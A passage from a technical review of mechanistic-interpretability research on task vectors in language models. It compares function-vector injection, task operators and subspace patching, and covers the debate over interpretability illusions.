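| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Overwriting the last token's state | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

By comparison, injecting the task vector into the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that Hendel and colleagues used gave at least 75% of few-shot accuracy on 17 of 18 tasks, and at least 90% on ten of them.

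Even these figures overstate how well the methods work. Da Silva and colleagues took the best result over all layers and, for tuned function vectors, over many strengths and numbers of heads. With 50 test pairs per task in the function-vector runs, the best of many settings will owe part of its score to luck. They also divided by five-shot accuracy without subtracting the baseline, so even an injection that does nothing can get a high score.

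On the other hand, their tasks are harder than average. Eight of the eleven are translations between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian, and function vectors often failed when translating from English. Hendel and colleagues' results for Pythia 2.8B show the same asymmetry (a recovery rate of 24% from English to Spanish and 92% from Spanish to English), so it isn't limited to recent models or function vectors.

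Tuning matters more than the original experiments suggested. In a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector for capitals had little effect until Da Silva and colleagues built it from 128 heads. It kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads, which is hard to call a small set of task heads. Overwriting the state was more dependable in large models and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training, such as instruction tuning, improved results with function vectors on average but made overwriting less effective. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures but found no clear pattern.

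Li and colleagues repeated the dummy-query procedure on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models from 2025. In Gemma 3, the injected vectors recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy on only two counting tasks. In Qwen3, they also recovered less than half on choosing the first of five words and translating English to French. Where the procedure worked, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations restored more accuracy, and the ratio of restored to few-shot accuracy stayed fairly stable from one demonstration to 32. This is mild evidence for the use claim, because if a vector merely switched on a fixed ability, there would be no particular reason for the accuracy it restores to rise with few-shot accuracy.

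The same task can also give opposite results in models of similar size. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) subtracted the average state in prompts without demonstrations from the average state in few-shot prompts, and added the difference back at various strengths. Accuracy on hypernyms (giving "animal" for "dog") was 8.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 90.2% in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on capitalising words reached 41–87% in the Llama and Gemma models but at most 9% in Mistral. Accuracy on putting verbs in the past tense was high in all the models, at 82–98%. Whether injection succeeds or fails in one model is therefore weak evidence about whether the task has a usable vector in other models.

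### From triggering a task to explaining it

Successful injection shows that the vector is sufficient to trigger the task, but not that the model uses the vector in few-shot runs. The model may already have had the ability, and the vector may activate it through a mechanism that few-shot runs don't use.

It is fairly clear that the vector doesn't perform the task itself. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the injection have to carry out the task. Nadaf found that injection worked best on tasks the model already did well without it, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities. But every prompt in that study names or describes the task ("The opposite of hot is", "capital(Kenya) ="), so the correlations may partly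 reflect how well each model follows such prompts.

Vectors that don't come from demonstrations can also make a model perform a task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from written instructions and raised accuracy without demonstrations from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains the vectors directly instead of extracting them. A trained vector could work well even if no few-shot run produced anything like it. A vector extracted from demonstrations is more likely to be part of the few-shot mechanism, since the model computed it during a few-shot run, but later layers may still make little use of it when the demonstrations are available.

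A rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that the vector carries the right task. *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B had to move a month forward by $k$ places, with a separate function vector for each $k$ from 0 to 11. Even when the demonstrations had used only the months from September to December, injecting the vectors raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. But 95% of the outputs in that condition were a month next to the query, whatever the value of $k$. Such answers are right or nearly right for shifts of 0, 1 and 11, and getting only those three shifts right would give an average of 25%. With all twelve months in the demonstrations, the vectors did carry the intended shift more often than not. The result covers one small model and one kind of task, but the problem is easy to check for by counting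 how often the injected run produces the answers of the most plausible wrong task.

A stricter comparison uses the model's probabilities for all the possible answers. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measure the average discrepancy between the few-shot and injected runs as

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{injected}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

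where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a film review is positive, and the few-shot run gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 while the injected run gives it 0.6. Both runs count as correct, but the divergence is about 0.23. On four text classification tasks in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Kwon and colleagues found that a smaller discrepancy generally went with higher accuracy.

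Matching the probabilities still doesn't establish a shared mechanism, as their own method illustrates. To reduce the discrepancy, they fit a linear map that predicts how demonstrations change the model's final state, and add the predicted change after the last layer. This beat earlier task vectors by 9.2% on average over eight classification tasks and five models. But no later layers remain to use the added vector as an instruction, so it approximates the result of reading the demonstrations without reproducing the process.

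Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also provide direct evidence, in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, that a transformer can learn from demonstrations without forming a strong task vector. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch to predict the outputs of a linear function from examples. Injecting an extracted state gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, far better than the 1.2 of random predictions but worse than real demonstrations. They then trained a second version with an additional objective that rewarded accurate predictions from the injected state alone. In this version, injection worked nearly as well as demonstrations, while performance with demonstrations stayed about the same. These are tiny models trained on an artificial problem, and large language models may well behave differently.

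## What a single added vector fails to reproduce

Fixed task vectors can restore most of the few-shot accuracy on tasks such as naming capitals, but almost none on some other tasks. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at reversing a sequence of letters from 0% to 48%, while injecting an extracted vector raised it to only 6%. Such a gap could mean that the extraction method was poor, that the model doesn't represent the task as a single direction, or that the demonstrations also work through a second mechanism.

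### A vector that acts like one demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect task vectors to fail on certain tasks. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, they conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, which the model has formed as a weighted sum of the real ones.

Their argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention. It has to predict $y = Wx$ from examples, where the matrix $W$ changes from prompt to prompt. The best one-layer model of this kind estimates $W$ from the demonstrations, up to a constant, as

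$$W' \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

and then applies $W'$ to the query. Dong and colleagues show that when a separator such as an arrow stands between each input and its output, training can lead the model to store weighted sums of the demonstrations at the arrows. After injection into a prompt without demonstrations, the model has only one pair to learn from, $x_{tv} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $y_{tv} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, so its estimate is

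$$W' \propto y_{tv}\, x_{tv}^\top$$

This matrix has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. Suppose the task is to swap two items, written as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The two demonstrations together give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank two and swaps the items correctly. If the model first condenses the demonstrations into one with equal weights, $x_{tv}$ and $y_{tv}$ are both $(1,1)$, and the estimate becomes

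$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This sends either item to $(1,1)$, an equal mixture of the two answers. Other weights don't help, because all outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line through the origin, and no such line contains both right answers. In general, a rank-one matrix can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

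To test this in a real model, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch the case of each letter, whichever case it starts in. These are the accuracies of Llama-7B with ten demonstrations and with an injected vector:

| Task | Forward: few-shot / vector | Inverse: few-shot / vector | Mixed: few-shot / vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
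| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| English to Spanish | 92% / 88% | 89% / 75% | 64% / 43% |
| Present to past tense | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |

The first row is the clearest example. The model does the mixed task perfectly with demonstrations, and a vector works well for each direction separately, but on the mixed task the vector produces the right letter with nearly random capitalization. The last row is weaker evidence because the model gets only 52% even with demonstrations.

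The vector did work on copying letters (98%, compared with 100% for demonstrations) and on antonyms (73%, compared with 83%). Dong and colleagues match these to the two exceptions, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. The antonym match is loose, because it assumes that the model represents "happy" and "sad" as opposite vectors. Perhaps models are trained far more on finding opposites than on switching case, so their later layers have an antonym ability that the vector can trigger. If so, we would expect much the same results without any limit on rank.

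The theorem applies only to the linear model. In a real transformer, the layers after the injection are non-linear, and a vector could in principle cause them to run a procedure of any rank. The failures on mixed tasks fit the rank-one account, but they don't rule out that some vector could succeed.

The comparison with a single demonstration also holds only roughly. In Llama-13B, an injected vector scored 69% on factual tasks, about the same as one demonstration (70%). On linguistic tasks it scored 85%, compared with 56% for one demonstration, which may be because a blend of ten demonstrations is a better example than a typical single one. On mixed tasks the vector scored 51%, between the scores for one demonstration (45%) and two (56%), which is closer to what the conjecture predicts.

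### How demonstrations combine

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* gives more direct evidence that real models build the vector as a weighted sum. It tests six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on ten tasks. Five are ordinary: capitals, athletes' sports, the countries of national parks, the past tense and English-to-French translation. The other five include ambiguous demonstrations, such as "let → let" for the past tense, which also fits a copying task.

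The weighted sum closely matches the full function vector, but most of the similarity comes from a component that all prompts for the task share. When the researchers paired each full vector with single-demonstration vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity was often 0.80–0.85, compared with at least 0.925 for the right ones. The higher similarity for the right prompts is still good evidence that each demonstration makes its own contribution.

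Injecting the reconstructed vectors is a better test. With three or five demonstrations, the vectors kept most of the accuracy of the full function vectors. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, the reconstructed vector for capitals reached 94% of the original's accuracy in Gemma-2 2B and 112% in Gemma-2 9B. For the ambiguous past-tense task, the figures were 88% and 82%.

These percentages are relative to the original function vector, not to few-shot accuracy. If a function vector gets 50% on a task where demonstrations get 90%, a perfect reconstruction of the vector also gets 50%. The decomposition therefore explains how the model forms the vector, but not what the vector lacks.

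The weighting also departs from the simple linear model, in which the weights depend only on a demonstration's position. In five-shot prompts for the ambiguous past-tense task, Gemma-2 2B gave the two unambiguous demonstrations weights of 0.39 and 0.50, and the three ambiguous ones 0.21, 0.07 and −0.01. The model adds the demonstrations' contributions, but it sets their weights by comparing the demonstrations with one another, which is not a linear operation.

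### Replaying a scaling as well as an added term

Adding a vector to the residual stream leaves everything else in it unchanged. Real demonstrations also do something else, because they take attention away from the query. An attention head outputs a weighted average, with weights that sum to one. Let $u'$ be the head's output with the demonstrations masked, $w$ the share of attention that stays on the other tokens, and $b$ the contribution from the demonstrations. The head's actual output is then exactly

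$$u = w\,u' + b$$

If 80% of a head's attention goes to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.2, and the head passes on information from the query at a fifth of the strength it would otherwise have. The change the demonstrations cause, $(w-1)u' + b$, depends on the query through $u'$, so no fixed vector can reproduce it for every query.

Xiong and colleagues use this identity to construct what they call a task operator. They run the model on 32 few-shot prompts with the same eight demonstrations and different queries, and average $w$ and $b$ for every head. They then apply these averages to prompts without demonstrations. Each fixed token of the template (such as "Output:") gets its own averages. All the words of the query share one set, and all the generated tokens share another.

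They tested the method on eight tasks and four models. Here are some of the results for the two larger models:

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Overwritten state | Function vector | Task operator | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English to French | 2% | 53% | 64% | 72% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversing letters | 0% | 6% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removing repeated letters | 0% | 2% | 2% | 28% | 38% |
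| Llama-3.1-8B, maths word problems | 38% | 41% | 42% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, reversing letters | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, removing repeated letters | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |

On the word problems in Llama, the operator has a recovery rate of 90%, while the two vectors have rates of 8% and 9%. The operator also seems to imitate the few-shot run, not just improve accuracy. Averaging over more prompts moved its score towards the few-shot result on two tasks, lowering it from 56% to 52% on reversing letters and raising it from 20% to 28% on removing repeated letters.

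But the improvement may not come from the scaling, because the operator also changes every layer and every token, including those the model generates, while the two vectors enter at a single layer. When Xiong and colleagues limited the operator to the template tokens in Qwen3-4B, translation accuracy stayed at 67%, but letter-reversal accuracy dropped from 39% to 8%, not far above the 2% from an overwritten state. For letter reversal, most of the advantage came from acting on more tokens.

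They also removed the scaling, again at the template tokens only, and refitted the added term. Accuracy fell to 0% on all five tasks that involved words or letters, although overwriting one state in the same model gave 44% on translation and 92% on capitalizing letters. The version without scaling also lowered accuracy on word problems to 35%, from 75% with no intervention. Adding an average shift at every layer evidently damages the computation, so the zeros don't show that adding a well-chosen vector would fail.

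The results for the linear claim are mixed. The averaged $w$ and $b$ don't depend on the particular query, which supports Hendel and colleagues' proposal that the model can reduce demonstrations to a reusable representation. But on the harder tasks, that representation seems to be spread over many heads and tokens, and a single direction at one position leaves most of few-shot accuracy unexplained.

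Tasks that require the model to analyse a whole sentence show a similar gap. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether models could find the negation word in sentences such as "I do not call customer service often" and identify its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. They kept only the sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations. Injected vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B on finding the word, but only 0–50% on identifying the scope.

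Injection may have done poorly because the scope usually contains several words, while these vectors have mostly worked on short answers. However, it also did poorly when the model only had to give the last word of the scope. In that version, few-shot accuracy before filtering was just 25% in GPT-J and 33% in Qwen3-4B, so the model probably got some of the remaining sentences right by chance, and a good task vector would not be expected to reproduce those successes.

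### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

A vector can also restore task recognition, such as identifying "positive" and "negative" as the possible labels for a review, without restoring task learning, the ability to choose the correct label. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads responsible for each. They classed a head as a recognition head if its output pointed strongly towards the label words as a group, and as a learning head if its output favoured the correct label over the others.

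In Llama-3-8B, tested on seven classification datasets, ablating the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still gave labels but more often the wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues then built task vectors from each group and injected them into prompts without demonstrations. The recognition vectors restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, and the learning vectors had less effect. This makes sense if the model can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and needs only the words to answer with. High injection accuracy on such datasets is therefore weak evidence that the vector contains the mapping. The learning vectors did better when the task was to write a review with a given sentiment,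 a task with no fixed set of labels.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* tested whether a trained vector transfers to other tasks. A vector trained on one dataset about whether a statement follows from a text scored 46% on another with the same true/false labels, and at most 1.3% on five unrelated tasks. The 46% is about what guessing between the two labels would give, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels but not the ability to choose between them.

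Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, divide a single task vector into a recognition part, a learning part and a remainder. On two tasks with two labels each, adding the recognition part changed the model's preference for labels over other words but hardly affected its choice between the labels. The learning part changed that choice. They caution that this doesn't establish that the two parts are the processes the model uses.

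If the learning part directly raises "positive" relative to "negative", it does so for good and bad reviews alike. This can correct a bias towards one label, but the information that separates good reviews from bad ones has to come from the query. Consistent with this, Horiba and colleagues often found the highest accuracy when they gave the learning part a small weight.

### Telling the explanations apart

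The simplest way to test whether poor extraction explains the low accuracy of extracted vectors is to train a vector to produce the right answers. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* did this at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Over seven tasks, the trained vector averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for a vector from the last token's state, 37.3% for a function vector, and slightly under 80% for demonstrations. Each intervention added just one vector at one token, so the trained vector closed the average gap between extracted vectors and demonstrations without a more complex intervention. For these tasks, the weak results of extracted vectors are not evidence that a single vector is too simple.

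Reweighting the parts of an extracted vector can also raise its score. In the smallest Llama model that Horiba and colleagues tested, a sentiment vector taken from written instructions scored 11.2%. After they reweighted its recognition and learning parts, it scored 79.6% on new examples. A vector taken from demonstrations improved much less, from 80.4% to 82.8%. Reweighting along random directions also helped in some cases, so a low score may only mean that the parts were in the wrong proportions.

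Training could also settle the rank-one question. The seven tasks include antonyms, but none resembles switching the case of letters or reversing a sequence. If a trained vector could switch case in both directions, the extraction method would be responsible for the failure that Dong and colleagues found. If training failed at every layer while demonstrations still gave 100% accuracy, the case against a single vector would be much stronger. Isolating the effect of scaling in task operators would likewise require training the added terms for accuracy, at the same heads and tokens as the full operator.

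Testing for a second mechanism requires a prompt that still contains demonstrations. Yang and colleagues scrambled the characters in the demonstrations' texts but kept the labels intact, which left no mapping to learn. Ablating the learning heads then barely affected performance, but ablating the recognition heads still severely damaged it. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, the effects reversed. This is good evidence that few-shot accuracy in classification depends on at least two separable processes. It also shows that the recognition heads are tied to particular label words, since the model could evidently recognise the new labels without them.

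## Patching a subspace of the residual stream

A linear task representation should occupy a direction or a small subspace, but most of the patches described so far replaced a whole state. In Llama-3-8B that state has 4,096 dimensions and can encode the task, the query, the answer and much else. A subspace patch, $r \leftarrow r + P(r^{\text{clean}} - r)$, replaces only the component of the corrupted run's state $r$ that lies in the subspace onto which $P$ projects, using the same component from the clean run. Using $I - P$ instead of $P$ replaces the component in the orthogonal complement. If the task representation lies in the subspace, patching with $P$ should restore most of the few-shot accuracy and patching with $I - P$ should restore little.

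### Choosing the subspace

One way to find a subspace uses only recorded activations. The experimenter runs the model on $n$ prompts, stores the states as the rows of a matrix $H$, and stores a numerical label for each prompt in the rows of a matrix $Y$. The cross-covariance

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^\top Y$$

measures how the states and the labels vary together. A singular value decomposition of $C$ then ranks directions in the state by the strength of this relationship, and the experimenter keeps the strongest ones. The effect of the patch plays no part in the choice.

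The other way is to train the subspace on the effect of the patch. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced. It starts from a hypothesis about what a subspace represents, which predicts how the output should change when that value changes:

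1. Rotate the donor's and the recipient's states into new coordinates.
2. Copy some of the donor's coordinates into the recipient.
3. Rotate the result back and let the run continue.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the predicted output.

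A tiny network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. The network should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the inputs (1, 1) give 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit represented the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the answer to "true". But the units then add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer remains "false". Undoing the rotation recovers the inputs as coordinates. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and after rotating back, the hidden units add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

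In basic DAS the experimenter chooses the number of coordinates, while a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates as a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The orthogonal complement should have this role if the patched subspace is complete.

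A perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace that scored 100% as a representation of whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). The subspace instead held the identities of the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

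### A small subspace that restores most of the gap

Tang and colleagues applied the cross-covariance method to few-shot prompts. They took 34 relations, such as country to capital, from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. For each relation, they tested 90 held-out queries with 12 demonstrations each. They corrupted prompts by making the demonstrations inconsistent, for instance by shuffling the labels.

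They fitted the subspace to states at the last token after layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, and kept as many directions as they needed to cover 98% of the squared singular values. This gave 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. The same procedure at the 27th layer of Qwen2.5-7B gave 45 of 3,584. The accuracies were:

| What the patch replaces | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% |
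| The fitted subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Everything outside it | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| The whole state | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Clean few-shot run, for comparison | 66.0% | 57.0% |

Patching the subspace gives a recovery rate of 78.8% in Llama and 83.7% in Qwen. The complement has more than 50 times as many dimensions, but patching it restores nothing in Llama and makes performance worse in Qwen. The baseline is unclear because Tang and colleagues describe it as a corrupted run in one place and a zero-shot run (one without demonstrations) in another. These two baselines can give very different recovery rates, as they did for function vectors.

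They also swapped relations. For example, copying the state from a prompt that asks for Kenya's official language into one that asks for its capital should make the model name the language. In Llama, copying the whole state redirected the answer in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other, about the model's normal accuracy on the target relations. In Qwen, the figures were 69% and 61% for the whole state, 59% and 56% for the subspace, and 8% and 5% for the complement.

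In a further Llama experiment, patching the fitted 73-dimensional subspace redirected 58.8% of answers to the new relation. The rate was 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3% for one fitted to an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no patch. Not every 73-dimensional subspace therefore has this effect, but the random subspace is a weak control. A random 73-dimensional subspace captures on average only 1.8% of the squared length of a change, so patching it probably moves the state much less than patching the fitted one does. Controls matched for the size of the change would remove this difference.

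The complement does contain useful information. In another test, Tang and colleagues measured how demonstrations change the state, split that change into the subspace part and the complement, and added each separately to a run without demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 12, few-shot accuracy rose from 55% to 75%. Accuracy rose from 51% to about 66% with the subspace part, and from 39% to 58% with the complement. If the model scored about 40% without demonstrations here too, the complement alone closed about half of the gap at 12 demonstrations. The 0% in the main experiment therefore doesn't prove that everything outside the subspace is irrelevant in general.

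Results were also more mixed on translation. The demonstrations translated English words into either French or Spanish without naming the language, and the experiment tested whether a 92-dimensional subspace carried the choice of language. Patching it from a French run into a Spanish one gave the French word 29.6% of the time, a recovery rate of 40.5%, compared with 72.0% for the whole state. But in the swap test, the same subspace redirected about 66% of answers. The two tests look almost identical as described, and it isn't clear why their results differ so much.

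### The task or the answer

In the main experiment, the donor and recipient runs used the same query, so the patch could have restored accuracy by transferring either the relation ("name the capital") or the answer ("Nairobi").

The way Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace makes the second reading more likely. The decoder scores each possible next token by comparing the final state with that token's output vector. In Tang and colleagues' cross-covariance, each prompt's label is the output vector of the correct answer's first token. The fit therefore favours directions that predict "Nairobi" for Kenya and "Paris" for France, whether or not those directions also represent "capital". In another experiment, they projected the answer's output vector onto the subspace and used the result as the ideal direction against which to measure the model's state.

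The subspace's 73 dimensions also suggest that many of its directions reflect differences between queries within a relation, as answers do. The average states of 34 relations can differ along at most 33 directions, so a subspace that only distinguished the relations would need no more than 33 dimensions. Estimation noise may have inflated the figure of 73, since the estimate fell from 69 to about 61 in a separate check as the number of examples grew, but 61 is still well above 33.

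The choice of layer also matters because after layer 30 of 32, at most two layers remain to look up a capital. When Tang and colleagues patched the whole state at different depths, the patch had almost no effect up to layer 14 and became much more effective only after layer 21. By contrast, the last-token task vectors that Zheng and colleagues extracted from LLaMA-7B, which also has 32 layers, worked best at layers 12–15. We would expect a late rise if the patch were copying answers. However, the models and prompts differ, and the layers after an early patch can still read misleading demonstrations.

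The swaps don't show whether the patched subspace carries the task or the answer. The donor prompt for "official language" used the same country, so its state may already contain "Swahili". The equal-rank controls don't distinguish these possibilities either, since neither a random subspace nor one fitted to other answers should contain the right answer.

Tang and colleagues have other evidence that the subspace represents the task. When they rewrote a prompt in three formats, the states had a cosine similarity of 0.98 inside the subspace, compared with 0.89 overall. States in the subspace also cluster by relation rather than format. But rewriting a prompt doesn't change its answer, and answers to the same relation are similar (they are all cities, or all languages), so a subspace that represents the answer would probably show the same pattern.

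Using a donor with a different query, such as "Brazil →", would mostly distinguish task information from a stored answer. If patching the subspace into a corrupted "Kenya →" run produces "Nairobi", the subspace carries task information that the remaining layers can apply to a new country. If patching produces "Brasília", the subspace carries the donor's answer. If patching has no effect, the subspace's contents may be usable only with the donor's query.

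At layer 30, even a real task representation might arrive too late for the model to use it. A failure would therefore show that patching at this layer doesn't transfer the task, but it wouldn't rule out a task subspace in an earlier layer. A good experiment would also test intermediate layers and fit the subspace to the relation instead of the answer.

Donor activations can come from prompts other than the recipient's. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) averages whole states over a set of examples and writes the average into the run for a new query. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) patches subspaces from addition prompts into prompts about months in a Llama model. If the donor computes 5 + 9 = 14, the patched run should answer "February", because month 14 is the second month of the second year. A copied answer would be "14", so "February" is evidence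 that the subspace carries an intermediate value that the recipient's later layers convert into a month.

### A pathway the network normally leaves inactive

A subspace patch can also produce the right output through a route that ordinary runs don't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

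$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Unit 3 passes the input on. Take a recipient run with $x = 1$ and a donor run with $x = 5$:

| Part patched | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
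| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the diagonal direction appears to succeed, but the output is 5 only because the patch sets unit 2 to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. The two states have components $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$ along the direction, so the patch adds $4/\sqrt{2}$ times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), and unit 3 keeps the recipient's value. The direction combines a disconnected part (unit 1), which differs between the runs, with a dormant part (unit 2), which can change the output. Patching either unit alone has no effect on the output, but patching the diagonal direction uses the difference in unit 1 to change unit 2.

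Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this signal in two places, the hidden activations of the layer-8 feed-forward network, which had seemed unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

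| Part patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The rows correspond to two of their diagnostics. The first is to remove the disconnected part of the direction, which the next weights map to zero, and patch along what remains. The feed-forward network has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward network but little of it in the residual stream. The second diagnostic is to patch the whole component. Doing this in the feed-forward network slightly strengthened the right answer.

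Another diagnostic is how much ordinary activations vary along each part. In the feed-forward network, the disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the connected part, as expected if the connected part was dormant. An effective direction could be found even after the network's weights were replaced with random ones. This is strong evidence that such directions can exist without the network having learned anything about the task.

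They recommend patching the residual stream, because every update at a token position passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch. Tang and colleagues did this, and they didn't train their subspace on the effect of the patch. A dormant pathway is therefore a less likely explanation of their result than a copied answer.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the supposed illusions are real facts about how a network represents information. Nothing keeps variation in the data out of directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

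Their main example is unit 3 of the toy network. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the connected part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching unit 3 itself changes it to 5. The diagnostic therefore seems to reject the one direction everybody considers genuine.

This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the subspace that this part spans, which means rescaling it to length one. The output is then 5, and unit 3 passes. But the diagonal direction passes too, because the toy network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same connected part apart from its length and sign. Without rescaling, the diagonal direction gives 2.6, a better score than unit 3's. The toy network therefore can't be used to check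 whether this diagnostic detects a dormant pathway, although it does illustrate how one can arise.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the measurements. Patching the feed-forward direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference but changed only 4.2% of its answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to the answer, so three patches of this size could together reverse it. Both groups find the residual-stream direction more convincing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS scored about 4% in the feed-forward network and 70% in the residual stream.

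A third objection concerns a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that patching such a direction may only return the donor's answer, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This is good advice, but it isn't enough for few-shot prompts if the donor always has the same query as the recipient, because returning the donor's answer is then correct on held-out queries too.

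Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the computation. One can also describe the toy network as passing $x$ to the output along the diagonal direction, $-x$ along the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and $x$ through unit 3. The first two contributions always cancel in ordinary runs, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but consider exact cancellation an unlikely explanation in real models. The choice of description matters less for the share claim, because two contributions that always cancel explain none of the model's ordinary accuracy.

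### When a part has more effect than the whole

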